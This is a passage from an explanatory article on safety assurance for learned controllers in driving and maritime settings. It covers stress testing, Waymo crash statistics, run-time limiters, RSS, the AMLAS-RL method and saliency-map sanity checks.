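Percentages like these don't predict crash rates on the road, because the testers chose difficult cases on purpose. To estimate a rate, the group simulated whole laps of traffic and made dangerous manoeuvres by other drivers far more common than they really are. They corrected for this with *importance sampling*, which weights each crash by

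(real probability of the traffic behaviour) / (its probability in the simulator)

If a driver pulls out dangerously in 1 in 10,000 real encounters but 1 in 10 simulated ones, each resulting simulated crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The tester sees many crashes and still gets an unbiased estimate of the real crash rate, provided that the probabilities assumed for real traffic are right.

Over about 3,500 laps, the estimate for Autoware was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human average. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had designed a scenario for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one particular relative position, Autoware replanned its path and then froze. The developers fixed this after the group reported it. Autoware also kept going when it had right of way, even if other drivers plainly weren't going to stop. In another case, it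 stopped in an intersection for cross traffic that was facing a red light, because its prediction module ignored traffic lights.

Autoware is a set of separate modules, so these figures measure how well the method finds failures and are little evidence of how learned policies fail. The group also tested one largely learned driver, version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, on the real track. It passed all ten cases, five with a dummy vehicle turning left across its path and five with a dummy child crossing the road. With only ten passes, the upper limit on its failure rate in such cases is about 26%. Liu and colleagues claim only that the track tests show outsiders can test a commercial car.

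### Searching for failures

*Falsification* is a search for situations in which the system breaks a stated rule. The tester turns the rule into a score called *robustness*, which is positive when the vessel keeps the rule and negative when it doesn't. For the ferry rule, the score could be the smallest distance to the ferry minus 150 m. A vessel that holds its speed passes 179 m from a ferry travelling at 6 metres per second and scores +29. A search program then varies the ferry's speed and timing and keeps the changes that lower the score. At 4 metres per second, the distance is 120 m and the score is −30, so the program has found a failure.

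*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* applies this to a learned ship controller. The method requires the other ship to obey the COLREGs as well, because otherwise the search would find ways for it to ram the vessel. A vessel can't break a rule about crossings if the two ships never meet, so the search first steers them into an encounter and then looks for a violation. The researchers put the failures they found back into training. In open-sea simulations with two vessels, the resulting policies followed the rules more consistently. A failure used in training no longer works as an independent test, though, so the builders would need a fresh search for the safety case.

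Testers can also train the hostile traffic by reinforcement learning, a method called *adaptive stress testing*. Researchers had used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system before *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. In that paper, deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than a tree search, and did so more efficiently. Likelihood matters because a ferry that swerves wildly at full speed can hit almost anything, so engineers learn little from such a collision.

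Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained an adversary that commands several ships at once against a ship's collision-avoidance system. The adversary's reward favours chances to intercept the ship and discourages abrupt changes of course. The adversary receives only the information that the simulated subsystems expose, so it uses a network with memory to compensate for what is missing. The team reports that the trained adversary could also work against another version of the collision-avoidance system. This would ease the problem of updates, because the harbour builders could run the same adversary against each new policy the day they finish training it.

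An adversary can find failures, but it can't measure how often they would happen in service. If it finds none, the vessel may be safe or the search may have been poor. Any failures it finds are natural candidates for the targeted tests in AMLAS-RL.

### When a simulation counts

The 1.5 million clean trips would take a real vessel 32 years, or about a billion one-second steps. A simulator as fast as the one that ran 60 million steps in half an hour would finish them in a little over eight hours, but the evidence would be only as good as the simulator. If real ferries slow down unexpectedly on one crossing in 500 and simulated ferries never do, none of the 1.5 million trips tests how the vessel responds to a slowdown.

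The Michigan group checked its simulator by counting crashes among simulated human drivers. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types resembled Ann Arbor's. Few simulators come with a check this demanding, but it doesn't establish that simulated drivers react to an automated car as real drivers would. The tests also gave Autoware the true positions of other vehicles, which removed any errors its cameras and lidar might have made. Liu and colleagues call the gap between simulation and reality one of the most significant challenges for their approach.

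The harbour builders could make similar checks by comparing simulated stopping distances with measured ones, and simulated ferry movements with a year of AIS tracks. Road regulators have their own rules on when a simulation is credible enough to count as evidence.

### The crash record of a driverless fleet

A fleet that already carries passengers provides evidence without a simulator. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its cars' crashes with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

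| Crashes with an injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Across all crash types, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second reduction is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. A 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right.

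Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but its method has been peer reviewed, in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often reported nothing, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

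| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate divided by human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

Where an interval includes 1, the data are consistent with Waymo doing no better than people. The overall interval is well below 1, and IIHS's president concluded in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

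The main objections concern what the comparison includes:

- The human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so beating their average is a modest standard. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than theirs doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe".
- Judging which crashes people would have reported is subjective, and the mileage comes from Waymo.
- In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. This can't explain the drop in crashes without injuries.
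- Both comparisons leave out freeways, and neither applies to other companies.

Most of those companies publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which can show that a fleet has relatively many crashes of one kind but not whether it crashes less overall.

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. An individual death can also be poor evidence of how well a car drives. *Data*, an article on Tucson.com, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. The article also reports that Waymo paused freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no Waymo incidents connected with freeway construction in Phoenix. The company must therefore have learned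 of the problem from something other than the Phoenix crash record.

The most important limitation for an assurance case is that the record reflects the combined performance of the learned driver, the onboard layer that checks its paths, the remote staff who respond to its requests for guidance, and the managers who decide where it may operate. It also combines results from every software release. Suppose a limiter blocks 99 of every 100 actions that would have caused a crash, and the fleet crashes once per million kilometres. Without the limiter, the fleet's policy would crash once per 10,000 kilometres. Another fleet could have the same record with a much safer policy and no limiter. To tell the two apart, a reviewer would need a log of how often the limiter intervened.

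### A limiter for the harbour vessel

Engineers call the general design *run-time assurance*. An untrusted controller steers while a simpler safety controller stands by, and a switch selects which one is in control each second. For example, the vessel must stay 30 m from the moored barge but is heading straight for it at 3 m/s. Its thruster takes one second to reverse, after which the vessel slows by 0.1 m/s every second and travels another 3²/(2 × 0.1) = 45 m before stopping.

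1. *Predict.* Work out where the vessel will be after one more second of the policy's action, which is 3 m closer.
2. *Check.* Subtract the 3 m that it covers while the thruster reverses and the 45 m it needs to stop. See whether at least 30 m remains.
3. *Override.* If not, discard the policy's action and reverse the thruster now.

| Range to the barge | Clearance if the policy acts first | Decision |
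|---|---|---|
| 84 m | 33 m | Allow |
| 81 m | 30 m | Allow |
| 78 m | 27 m | Override |

Reversing at 78 m stops the vessel at 78 − 3 − 45 = 30 m, exactly on the limit.

A more obvious design would simulate the policy ten seconds ahead and switch to the safety controller if the simulated vessel came within 30 m of the barge. At 3 metres per second, this limiter does nothing until the range drops below 60 m. If it switches at 57 m, the vessel stops 9 m from the barge, well inside the 30 m limit. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that popular switching rules share this flaw, because inertia and delays can make a violation certain before the safety controller takes over.

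The remedy is to switch to the safety controller at the edge of the *recoverable set*, the states from which that controller can still keep the system safe. For the barge, this set contains the states with a range of at least 30 + v + 5v² metres at speed v, or 78 m at full speed. Engineers can allow for errors in the measured speed and range by replacing the single predicted position with a *reachable set*, which contains every position the vessel could occupy given those errors. They then keep the policy in command only while the whole reachable set lies inside the recoverable set.

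This is safe but can be too strict. A policy that is 78 m from the barge and about to turn away would lose command unnecessarily. Miller and colleagues therefore trained the switch itself by reinforcement learning, with a reward designed so that a non-negative optimal score guarantees safety. In most scenarios simulated with aircraft models, obstacles and other vehicles, their switch left the untrusted controller in command significantly more than existing methods did. However, a reviewer now has to examine a second learned component and its reward.

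### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known limiter rules for cars are *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. RSS turns the duties of a careful driver into formulas. For following another car, it assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can (b_max) while the car behind keeps accelerating at a rate a for a reaction time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. With speeds v_r for the rear car and v_f for the front one, the gap must be at least

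v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the required gap is 40 m. That is two seconds of driving, similar to the two-second rule that driving instructors teach. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared while the front car can still brake at 8, the required gap grows to 59 m. When the actual gap is shorter than the required one, the limiter makes the rear car brake.

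Other RSS rules cover sideways distance, right of way and hidden pedestrians. If every driver followed the rules there would be no collisions, but a car that follows them can still be hit by one that doesn't. RSS therefore also requires a car to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. Autoware broke this rule when it had right of way and did not yield. The mathematical proof that there would be no collisions depends on the braking rates and reaction times, so an assurance case needs measurements to support those numbers.

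### What a limiter takes for granted

Critics reply that a limiter can fail when its sensors or its model of the world are wrong. If the lidar misses a buoy, a limiter that uses the same lidar will miss it too. If a heavy load reduces the harbour vessel's braking from 0.1 to 0.08 metres per second squared, the vessel needs 56 m to stop, and the override at 78 m from the barge stops it 19 m short.

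Defenders answer that a limiter is small enough to verify. The barge rule depends on two measurements, so an engineer could test every speed up to 3 metres per second in steps of 0.1 and every range up to 400 m in steps of 1 m, which makes 12,431 cases. The policy has about 46 inputs, and testing every combination of only two values for each would take about 70 trillion cases. The limiter's assumptions also fit on one page, and the builders can address them one at a time, by giving the limiter a separate radar and testing the brakes after each change of load. This argument doesn't apply where the checking layer is itself a large learned system, and Waymo describes its layer as AI-based.

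I find the defence convincing for the moored barge. The ferry is harder because the limiter must rely on an assumption about how the ferry will move. Suppose it is designed for a ferry that travels at 6 metres per second and may turn in any direction. The small vessel takes 31 seconds to stop, during which it covers 48 m and the ferry up to 186 m. To be sure of stopping at least 150 m from the ferry, the vessel would have to start braking when the two were still 384 m apart. The encounter with the fast ferry began at 361 m, so this limiter would stop the vessel at once and prevent an acceptable passage 179 m from the ferry.

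To get any work done, the builders have to assume that the ferry will roughly hold its course, as the COLREGs require. The safety of the verified formula therefore depends on that assumption. The assumption is written down, though, so a harbour master can compare it with what the ferries do.

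## Combining the evidence in one assurance case

A harbour master who finds that real ferries often turn without warning has a reason to doubt the limiter. If the simulated ferries held a steady course, the finding also weakens the test results from simulation. The policy may also need more information about the ferry than it gets. An assurance case should record these connections so that a reader who finds one bad assumption can trace every claim that relies on it.

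*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), published by the University of York, describes a method for building such a case around a learned component. The method has six stages, from setting the scope to deployment. At each stage, engineers produce documents such as requirements or test results, then link them to a claim by filling in a ready-made argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Together, these arguments form the component's safety case. The method relies on the initial safety requirements being correct, so the safety case for the whole vessel has to justify them.

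AMLAS also has a separate team verify the model, using a dataset that the developers never see. The developers work with two other datasets, one for training and one for comparing candidate models. Every safety requirement needs at least one verification activity. If verification fails, the engineers return to an earlier stage and may have to reconsider the requirements.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for supervised learning, where a network might learn from photographs with the pedestrians already marked. A tester can check each of the network's answers against the correct one. Nobody has a list of correct rudder angles for the harbour vessel, and each angle the policy chooses changes what it observes next. A York team that included Hawkins therefore published an adaptation, AMLAS-RL, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* in July 2025.

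### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

| Stage | What engineers start with | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The system's safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the RL component | The safety requirements that fall to the RL component |
| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements from stage 1 | Versions that RL engineers can build to and test |
| 3. Data management | The RL safety requirements | Data requirements and their justification; a training plan; an internal test plan; a verification plan |
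| 4. Model learning | The RL safety requirements, training plan and internal test plan | The trained policy; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The RL safety requirements, verification plan and policy | Verification results and a log of how the team got them |
| 6. Deployment | The system's safety requirements and descriptions; the policy; realistic scenarios | Integration test results; a log of erroneous behaviour |

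The biggest change from AMLAS comes in stage 3. An RL policy generates its own data as it acts in a simulator, so the engineers write three plans where AMLAS asks for three datasets. The developers never see the verification plan. The data requirements still cover the four properties that AMLAS lists, but they now apply largely to the simulator. For the harbour vessel, they would be:

- *Accuracy:* the simulated vessel turns and stops like the real one.
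- *Completeness:* the scenarios cover every wind and ferry speed in the operational design domain.
- *Relevance:* the simulated lidar and AIS readings resemble those that the real vessel will receive.
- *Balance:* training returns often enough to situations that matter but seldom arise.

The reward comes up in three stages. Engineers write it in stage 4 and record it in the development log, along with any separate cost function. They should think about it in stage 2, because a requirement that is hard to turn into a reward is likely to cause trouble later. The training plan in stage 3 should also cover it, because the reward influences which situations the agent explores and so affects the data that stage 3 should control. The York team acknowledge this overlap and leave it to future work.

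The York team give the reward a smaller role than people who favour starting with it may want. They treat the reward earned in training as a sign of whether the agent is learning, but as little evidence of how it behaves overall. The development log includes the reward formula, but none of the listed outputs is a review of that formula, such as Knox and colleagues' calculation of the break-even collision rate.

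### A simulated delivery vehicle

The York team demonstrate the method on a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. Each mission places the vehicle, its goal, one obstacle and eight unsafe zones at random. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and loses one per time step. A hazard study found that about 20 steps or more in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk. The vehicle has three safety requirements:

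1. Reach the goal with energy left, with a probability of at least 60%.
2. Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
3. Collide with the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions.

The policy receives 48 range readings. There are 16 for the goal, 16 for the unsafe zones and 16 for the obstacle, spaced every 22.5 degrees around the vehicle. Its two outputs set the wheel speeds. The team trained it with DDPG, the actor-and-critic method that the Osaka ship controller also uses, and planned an initial 500 training episodes. The intended reward at each step is

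R = β × (reduction in distance to the goal) − c

where c is 0.1 for a step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

The developers then ran 1,000 internal trials and judged that the policy met the requirements. The verification team ran 500 more trials with random positions, and another 250 in which the vehicle started only 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle.

They also used *model checking*, which calculates the probability of an outcome from a simplified mathematical model. Each state in their model consists of the mission status, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. They used 5,000 trials to estimate the probability of moving from one state to another. A program called PRISM then calculated the probabilities of arriving and of colliding.

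| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | 95% interval | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 1,000 | 60.2% | 57% to 63% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| General verification | 500 | 60.8% | 56% to 65% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Targeted verification | 250 | 57.6% | 51% to 64% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 5,000 | 60.4% | 59% to 62% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

(The intervals are a separate calculation from the number of trials, and the last one treats the model-checking result as 5,000 ordinary trials. The internal collision rate can't come from exactly 1,000 trials, since it would mean 75.6 collisions.)

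In the targeted trials the vehicle missed the first two requirements. Its success rate was 57.6%, below the required 60%, and it took 23.48 steps, above the limit of 20. The York team advise returning to stage 3 to revise the plans, so this vehicle never reached deployment.

### How much the trials prove

All four intervals include success rates below 60%, so none of the tests shows that the vehicle meets the first requirement. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would score 60.2% or better in more than a fifth of such internal tests. The vehicle would have had to succeed in about 62.5% of the 1,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 60%. At an observed rate of 60.2%, the developers would have needed about 160,000 trials to show the same.

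The targeted result, by contrast, may have missed the requirement by chance. The vehicle succeeded 144 times, whereas one that exactly met the requirement would average 150 successes and would have 144 or fewer about a quarter of the time. The York team therefore haven't proved that starting near the obstacle lowers the success rate. But in a safety case the builders must show that the vehicle meets the requirement, and they can't do that with these trials. It is also uncertain whether the vehicle meets the third requirement, since 19 collisions in 250 trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 12%.

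The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps on each mission, but the tests report only averages. If four missions in five spend 5 steps in unsafe zones and the fifth spends 60, the average is 16, yet a fifth of the missions spend three times the limit there. The internal average of 15.94 shows only that at most about 80% of missions reached 20 steps. The targeted average of 23.48 is above the limit, so some missions must have broken it. The verification team could have checked the requirement directly by counting the missions that exceeded 20 steps.

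Model checking with PRISM doesn't fill this gap. The calculation is exact for the simplified model, but the model's probabilities come from trials of the same policy in the same simulator. The model also keeps no running count of steps in unsafe zones, so PRISM gives another average. If the team added that count, PRISM could calculate the chance of more than 20 such steps.

### Reviewing the vehicle's reward and observations

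The paper's formulas contain two apparent errors. It prints the penalties as −0.1 and −10 and then subtracts them from the reward, so the vehicle would earn 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The state labels in the model-checking properties also appear to be swapped. The paper defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as arrival, but requires state 2 on at least 60% of missions and state 3 on no more than 10%.

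These are probably mistakes in the text, not in the experiment. If a collision had earned 10 points, the vehicle would have learned to aim for the obstacle, but it collided on fewer than 8% of missions. A verification team that swapped the labels in PRISM could still approve a vehicle that usually crashes, so a reviewer would need to check the code.

Even with the signs corrected, the reward doesn't match the requirements. Suppose that β is 1, the vehicle starts 3 m from its goal, and it avoids the unsafe zones. A successful mission earns 3 points, a collision halfway earns 1.5 − 10 = −8.5, and standing still earns nothing. If q is the share of missions that end in a collision, and all the others succeed, moving scores the same as standing still when

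3(1 − q) − 8.5q = 0

which gives q = 3/11.5, or 26%. The requirement allows 10%, and bringing the break-even rate down to that level would take a penalty of about 28.5. By similar arithmetic, a collision-free mission could spend up to 30 steps in unsafe zones before it scored less than standing still, although the limit is 20. The trained vehicle did much better than a 26% collision rate, so the low penalty didn't stop it from learning to avoid the obstacle. But the team couldn't cite this reward as evidence for the third requirement.

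The first requirement depends on energy, but the reward has no term for it. Training episodes could last 500 steps, twice as long as the vehicle's energy would. Unless later rewards are discounted, a vehicle receives the same reward for arriving after 400 steps as after 100, even though it would run out of energy before step 400.

The observations have gaps too. The 48 range readings don't include the remaining energy or the number of steps already spent in unsafe zones, and the policy network has no memory. The vehicle therefore can't speed up when its energy is low, and it can't detect that it has used 19 of its 20 permitted steps in unsafe zones. The team could have found these gaps in stage 3 by comparing each requirement with the list of inputs.

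### The missing explanation

The outputs listed in AMLAS-RL do not include an explanation of the policy. The York team mention the black-box nature of deep RL as a concern and suggest that model checking might reveal tendencies such as staying close to objects, but no stage of AMLAS-RL requires anyone to investigate why the policy acts as it does.

In the original AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues allow interpretability to be a safety requirement if engineers can link it clearly to a safety outcome. Verification may then involve showing explanations to experts. In their example, a system for diagnosing eye disease produces a map of the retina, and a verification team checks whether clinicians can interpret the map when they aren't shown the diagnosis. The harbour builders could test the supervising officer's display in a similar way.

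*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI in general, also allows for explanations. Its seven families of evidence include "mechanistic" evidence, which would presumably cover an account of what happens inside a model. This family is separate from empirical evidence, formal methods and field data.

The delivery vehicle's results show where an explanation might have helped. In the internal trials, 60.2% of missions succeeded and 7.56% ended in a collision, so the remaining 32% must have run out of energy. Successful missions ended with an average of 161 units of energy left, so they took about 89 steps. The missions that ran out of energy therefore failed despite having almost three times as many steps as a typical successful mission needed.

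The reward may be the cause. Suppose the vehicle is 0.5 m from the goal with an unsafe zone in the way. Finishing earns 0.5 points, but each step in the zone costs 0.1, so a vehicle that can't go round and needs more than five steps to cross will score better by stopping. Or the policy may go back and forth between two obstructions because it has no memory. An engineer could replay the failed missions and measure how strongly the unsafe-zone readings influence the wheel speeds. A strong influence just before a stop would support the first explanation, and moving the zone would test it. Under AMLAS-RL, the team would record the 32% and return to an earlier stage, but the method doesn't specify what to change.

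### A combined argument for the harbour vessel

The builders can now replace the two sub-claims in the harbour vessel's small safety case with five narrower ones under the same top claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Stage in AMLAS-RL | What fails if the evidence is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward ranks safe trips above unsafe ones | Review of the reward: break-even collision rate, loops, missing terms | 4 | The claim that further training will tend to make the vessel safer |
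| The policy and the limiter get the information they need in time | Search for matching observations; detection distances; sensor-failure tests | 3 | The claim that the policy and limiter will work with the real sensors |
| The policy responds to the ferry and not to something that happens to accompany it | Attributions, each confirmed by changing the input | None; 5 fits best | The claim that test results will still hold when an accidental cue changes |
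| The policy rarely breaks the requirements | 10,000 simulated trips; supervised trips in the harbour | 4 to 6 | The top claim, because nothing shows how the finished controller behaves |
| The limiter prevents most of the collisions that remain | Tests of every barge case; forced emergencies; a log of interventions | 6 | The claim to meet a strict limit on collisions |

Several claims rely on the assumptions that the simulated vessel moves like the real one and that ferries roughly hold their course, so each assumption needs its own entry in the assurance case.

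Combining tests with a limiter can save an enormous amount of testing. The limit of one collision per 6,700 km that 10,000 clean trips support is 150 times too high for a target of one per million. The tests and the limiter together would meet the target if the limiter prevented at least 149 of every 150 collisions that the policy would otherwise cause. By the 3/n rule, the builders could show this with about 450 forced emergencies in which the limiter succeeded every time. They would need 10,450 runs instead of 1.5 million. (Each limit has 95% confidence, so the builders can be at least 90% confident that both hold.)

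A policy that has completed 10,000 trips without incident won't produce 450 emergencies, so the testers would have to search for failures or run a deliberately bad policy. The calculation then assumes that the limiter handles the real policy's mistakes as well as it handled these artificial ones.

That assumption fails if both components share a blind spot. Suppose that one in 20 of the policy's collisions would involve a buoy that the lidar missed. A limiter that uses the same lidar can prevent no more than 95% of the collisions. The combined limit is then about one collision per 133,000 km, however many emergency tests the limiter has passed. Without the observation evidence, nobody would know the one-in-20 figure. This evidence is therefore more important than its place in stage 3 suggests, because the claims about the limiter and the policy depend on it equally.

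The reward review and the explanation are easier to do without. If the builders never retrain the policy, a fault in its reward matters only through the behaviour it has already produced, which testers can look for. If they do retrain it, the review helps them predict whether the new version will be better or worse before they have test results for it. Without the explanation, the testers would lose only some help in choosing which cues to vary. An attribution that fails its follow-up test should not count as evidence in the table.

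Removing evidence shows what a claim depends on, but a claim can also fail with all its evidence in place. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) includes generic templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. The templates, written for Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, also cover systems in which a safety monitor oversees a learned component. For the harbour vessel, one defeater might be that the simulated ferries never turn. The builders could answer it by adding turning ferries to the simulator or by narrowing the top claim to ferries that hold their course.

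### Safe configurations and safe stops

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, organise their argument by the state of the system instead of by the kind of evidence. Their top claim, that the RL system is acceptably safe, rests on four others:

- The system is in a safe configuration.
- It can change its configuration safely in response to rewards and penalties.
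- If it can't, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The last two claims expose a weakness in the harbour argument. The limiter can respond only by reversing the thruster until the vessel stops. This might avoid the barge but leave the vessel drifting across the ferry's route, or stop it suddenly in front of a following boat. The builders therefore also need to claim that the vessel can stop safely and remain safely stopped wherever the limiter may intervene. This claim fits in Hawkins and colleagues' stage 6, where engineers must show that the system detects erroneous behaviour and responds acceptably.

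The second claim concerns a system that keeps learning in service. AMLAS-RL's verification stage starts from a finished policy, and the original AMLAS requires engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, so neither suits a harbour policy that changes after each trip. Bragg and Habli suggest watching for *leading indicators*, signs that the system is drifting towards danger before an accident happens. They also discuss limiting what the system may learn, but warn that tight limits could prevent it from learning the safest action. Finally, they raise the possibility of a system that updates its own safety case, which they call "highly contentious".

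Their view of the reward matches much of what Knox and colleagues later found in driving. Costs need to be strict enough to limit the risk, but not so strict that they remove the benefit of using RL. However, they deliberately leave the evidence for their claims outside the paper's scope, so a builder gets a list of what to prove but no method for proving it.

### A model car and a car that takes instructions

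In 2024, Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues built a safety case for an RL component on the QCar, a physical model car made by Quanser. They adapted AMLAS and the safety case for SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* concentrates on hazard analysis, safety requirements and validation of the deployed system. It applies only three of the six AMLAS stages, after the component had already been developed.

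A manufacturer that wants approval for an existing controller is in the same position. It can still analyse the controller's hazards and test it, but if it discovers that the reward ignores energy or that the observations omit a ferry's speed, it has to retrain the controller or restrict its use. This is why the York team intend AMLAS-RL to run alongside development. The QCar has the advantage of being a physical vehicle, whereas the York vehicle exists only in simulation, though the team plan to move to a physical robot next.

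Passengers can give instructions to some newer driving systems, which creates hazards that none of these arguments covers. A *vision–language–action (VLA) model* takes in images and text, and produces driving actions and a commentary on them. A passenger might tell a car with such a model to reverse while a pedestrian is behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides two reusable arguments, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts safe ones.

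The builders need both arguments because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Ordinary hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so Yu and colleagues extended it with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. They divide each argument by driving situation, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking or reversing, because an instruction that is safe in one situation may be dangerous in another.

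They applied the patterns to SimLingo, a camera-only driving system, and produced a partial safety case that covers only its operation in the CARLA simulator. They list providing a commentary as one of SimLingo's five functions but leave patterns for explainability to future work, so their case doesn't establish that the commentary gives the real reason for a manoeuvre.

Yu and colleagues' procedure for building the case is to start with the claims, break them into smaller ones, and then search the system's documents for evidence that supports each. They say this helps engineers identify requirements that still lack support. The procedure could also encourage engineers to collect only favourable evidence, since it has no step for seeking evidence against a claim.

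Dearstyne and colleagues designed their framework, SAFE-RL, partly to avoid that bias. It replaces the claims of an ordinary safety case with 17 questions, and engineers must support each answer with evidence. The questions cover training scenarios, automatic overrides, what a human supervisor can see, and whether the records would let investigators analyse a failure. Explanations could help answer questions on the last two topics, so they have a clearer role in SAFE-RL than in AMLAS-RL.

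Three RL specialists tried the framework on their own projects, two with small drones and one with ground vehicles. One question was whether the system can detect situations unlike those in its training. The first specialist described measuring how far each new observation lies from the training data. Another admitted having no complete answer and assumed the drone would already have some form of anomaly detection. That assumption might never have been stated if the specialist had only needed to fill in a box labelled "the system detects unfamiliar situations".

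## Can explanations be trusted as safety evidence?

In the combined argument for the harbour vessel, an attribution counts as evidence only after a follow-up test has confirmed it. People who favour explanation can reasonably object that this rule is too strict. They treat an attribution or a surrogate as a measurement of the policy, with some error, and think it should need no more support than a lidar range does. Critics treat it as a plausible account of the policy. A chart that attributes the policy's action to the ferry looks right because a good officer would also have reacted to the ferry, but it would look just as right if the policy had reacted to something else.

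Researchers can partly test whether an explanation can be trusted. If it describes the policy, damaging the policy should change the explanation, and the policy should behave as the explanation predicts when the situation changes.

### Heat maps of scrambled networks

The best-known tests are several years old and concern *saliency maps*, which colour the parts of an image according to their influence on a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change greatly under this test. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and involves no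 training.

When the team tested integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after they had randomised many layers, but the signs of the contributions were scrambled almost at once. A person looking at the picture could easily have missed the change in signs.

The team also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as though the network had learned the digit's shape.

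*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much this proves, because the results depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed in the paper's own tests, where each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. Since a method can fail on one set of data and pass on another, a safety case can't rely on a published pass. The harbour builders would have to scramble their own policy's weights and recompute the attributions. If the method still attributes most of the decision to the ferry, it is useless for this policy.

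### Moving the tunnel

A saliency map can depend on a network's weights and still mislead the person who interprets it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Only three of them came with any further evidence.

Atrey and colleagues themselves tested the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. People draw this conclusion because agents often open a tunnel through the wall and the saliency map is bright around it. When the researchers reflected the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side, the bright patch didn't follow it, even when they reflected the ball and paddle as well. The agent hadn't learned a general habit of aiming at tunnels.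 The harbour policy that slows down at the 900 m mark has the same kind of fault.

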